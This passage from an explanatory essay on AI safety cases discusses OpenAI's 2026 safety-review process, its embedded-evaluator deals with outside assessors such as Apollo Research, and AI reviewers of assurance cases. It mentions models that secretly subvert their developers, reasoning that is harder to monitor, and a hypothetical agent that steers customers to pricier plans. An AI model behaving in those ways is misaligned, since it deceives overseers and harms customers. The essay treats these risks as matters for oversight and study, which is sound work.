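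A strong result in one row can't make up for a bad result in another. Suppose the agent passes its trial, and the postcode test then shows that it steers customers in some areas towards more expensive plans. If each of them pays £4 more, none of these changes counts as a failure in the trial, and the 0.1% bound is still correct. But the company would be treating people unfairly, and anyone who wanted to object couldn't learn the reason from its explanations.

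The explanations and the trial also support different parts of the argument. If the explanations turn out to be unfaithful, the company still knows the failure rate from the trial, but it loses much of its support for the claim that people can get mistakes corrected.

The residual column can include only doubts that someone has thought of. A specialist or a customer may add to the company's list, but nothing in the ledger can show that the list is complete. Huang makes the same point about undiscovered requirements. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

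### Who accepts a safety case

The team that built the agent has an interest in accepting its own case. In safety-critical industries, Yu and colleagues write, the developer usually prepares the case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers, and they may have to find the argument in hundreds of pages. These difficulties lead some to check the presentation without properly examining the reasoning.

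Companies that develop the most capable AI models have only recently begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

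According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and a live monitor that can alert someone and pause a run automatically. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deploying a finished model, so a phone company that rents the model can't use them to justify running its own agent unattended.

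The proposal would also have colleagues write down in advance how a run could go wrong, and would require the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist to approve the run, according to thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too, and wants a prevented attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident. He considers the list of safeguards far better than current practice but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A safety case also needs an argument that the safeguards are enough, which even a long list may not include.

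By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both are closer to the company than a certification authority would be. The process can lead to a refusal, as it did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI was free to decide otherwise.

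### Embedded evaluators and outside audits

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works temporarily within a company, with access to its internal systems. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported that month that OpenAI would let outsiders assess its safety cases during training, internal use and public release.

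In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo establishes it independently |
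| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests don't provoke subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. These claims are structured much like an assurance case. The last claim is especially important because, if it is false, a lack of observed attempts proves much less. OpenAI's own finding that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's is a possible undercutting defeater.

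The assessors have much less access than an employee does. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has too much say over what the assessors investigate.

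The assessments still have some value despite these objections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. But as thezvi notes, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI also still decides whether to go ahead after the assessors report their findings.

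A law could give an auditor rights that don't depend on the company's agreement. OpenAI links its assessments to commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the company also wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities, and will support state laws until then. To solve the problems with the November agreements, an audit law would have to settle what the auditor may see and publish, whom the auditor may interview, and who can stop a deployment if the case fails.

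The phone company doesn't have to wait for such a law. It could hire an outside auditor, let the auditor choose which runs to inspect, and agree in advance to publish the conclusions. A senior manager who doesn't answer to the agent's developers could then accept or reject the case. That manager should be able to restore the approval step without the developers' permission.

### Whether AI can review the case

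An AI reviewer could read all 500 pages of a case and every document it cites, which few people will do. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and had four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, automotive and computing projects. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they also reported problems that didn't exist and gave advice too general to use. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

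All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably write better reviews. But the study's numerical measures were coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can score well on all three and still miss a flaw that should have led to the case being rejected. AI judges have also tended to become more lenient when given a plausible justification, and an assurance case is a long, well-organised argument that a system is acceptable.

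The AI agents that helped METR analyse the Hugging Face attack made mistakes, which is a further reason for caution. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who found the agents' outputs often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The phone company can measure this by planting flaws in copies of its case. One copy could cite the old test with clerks as evidence about the unattended agent. Another could count ten runs on each of 30 accounts as 300 independent runs, and a third could apply the gate's guarantee to an agent without a gate. The company should mix these with sound versions and record how many of the flaws the reviewer finds and how many it reports that aren't there. A reviewer that does well could check every update to the case overnight and send the doubtful parts to a person. A person at the company should still decide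 whether to accept the case, because somebody there has to answer to customers for judging whether one overcharge in a thousand is tolerable.
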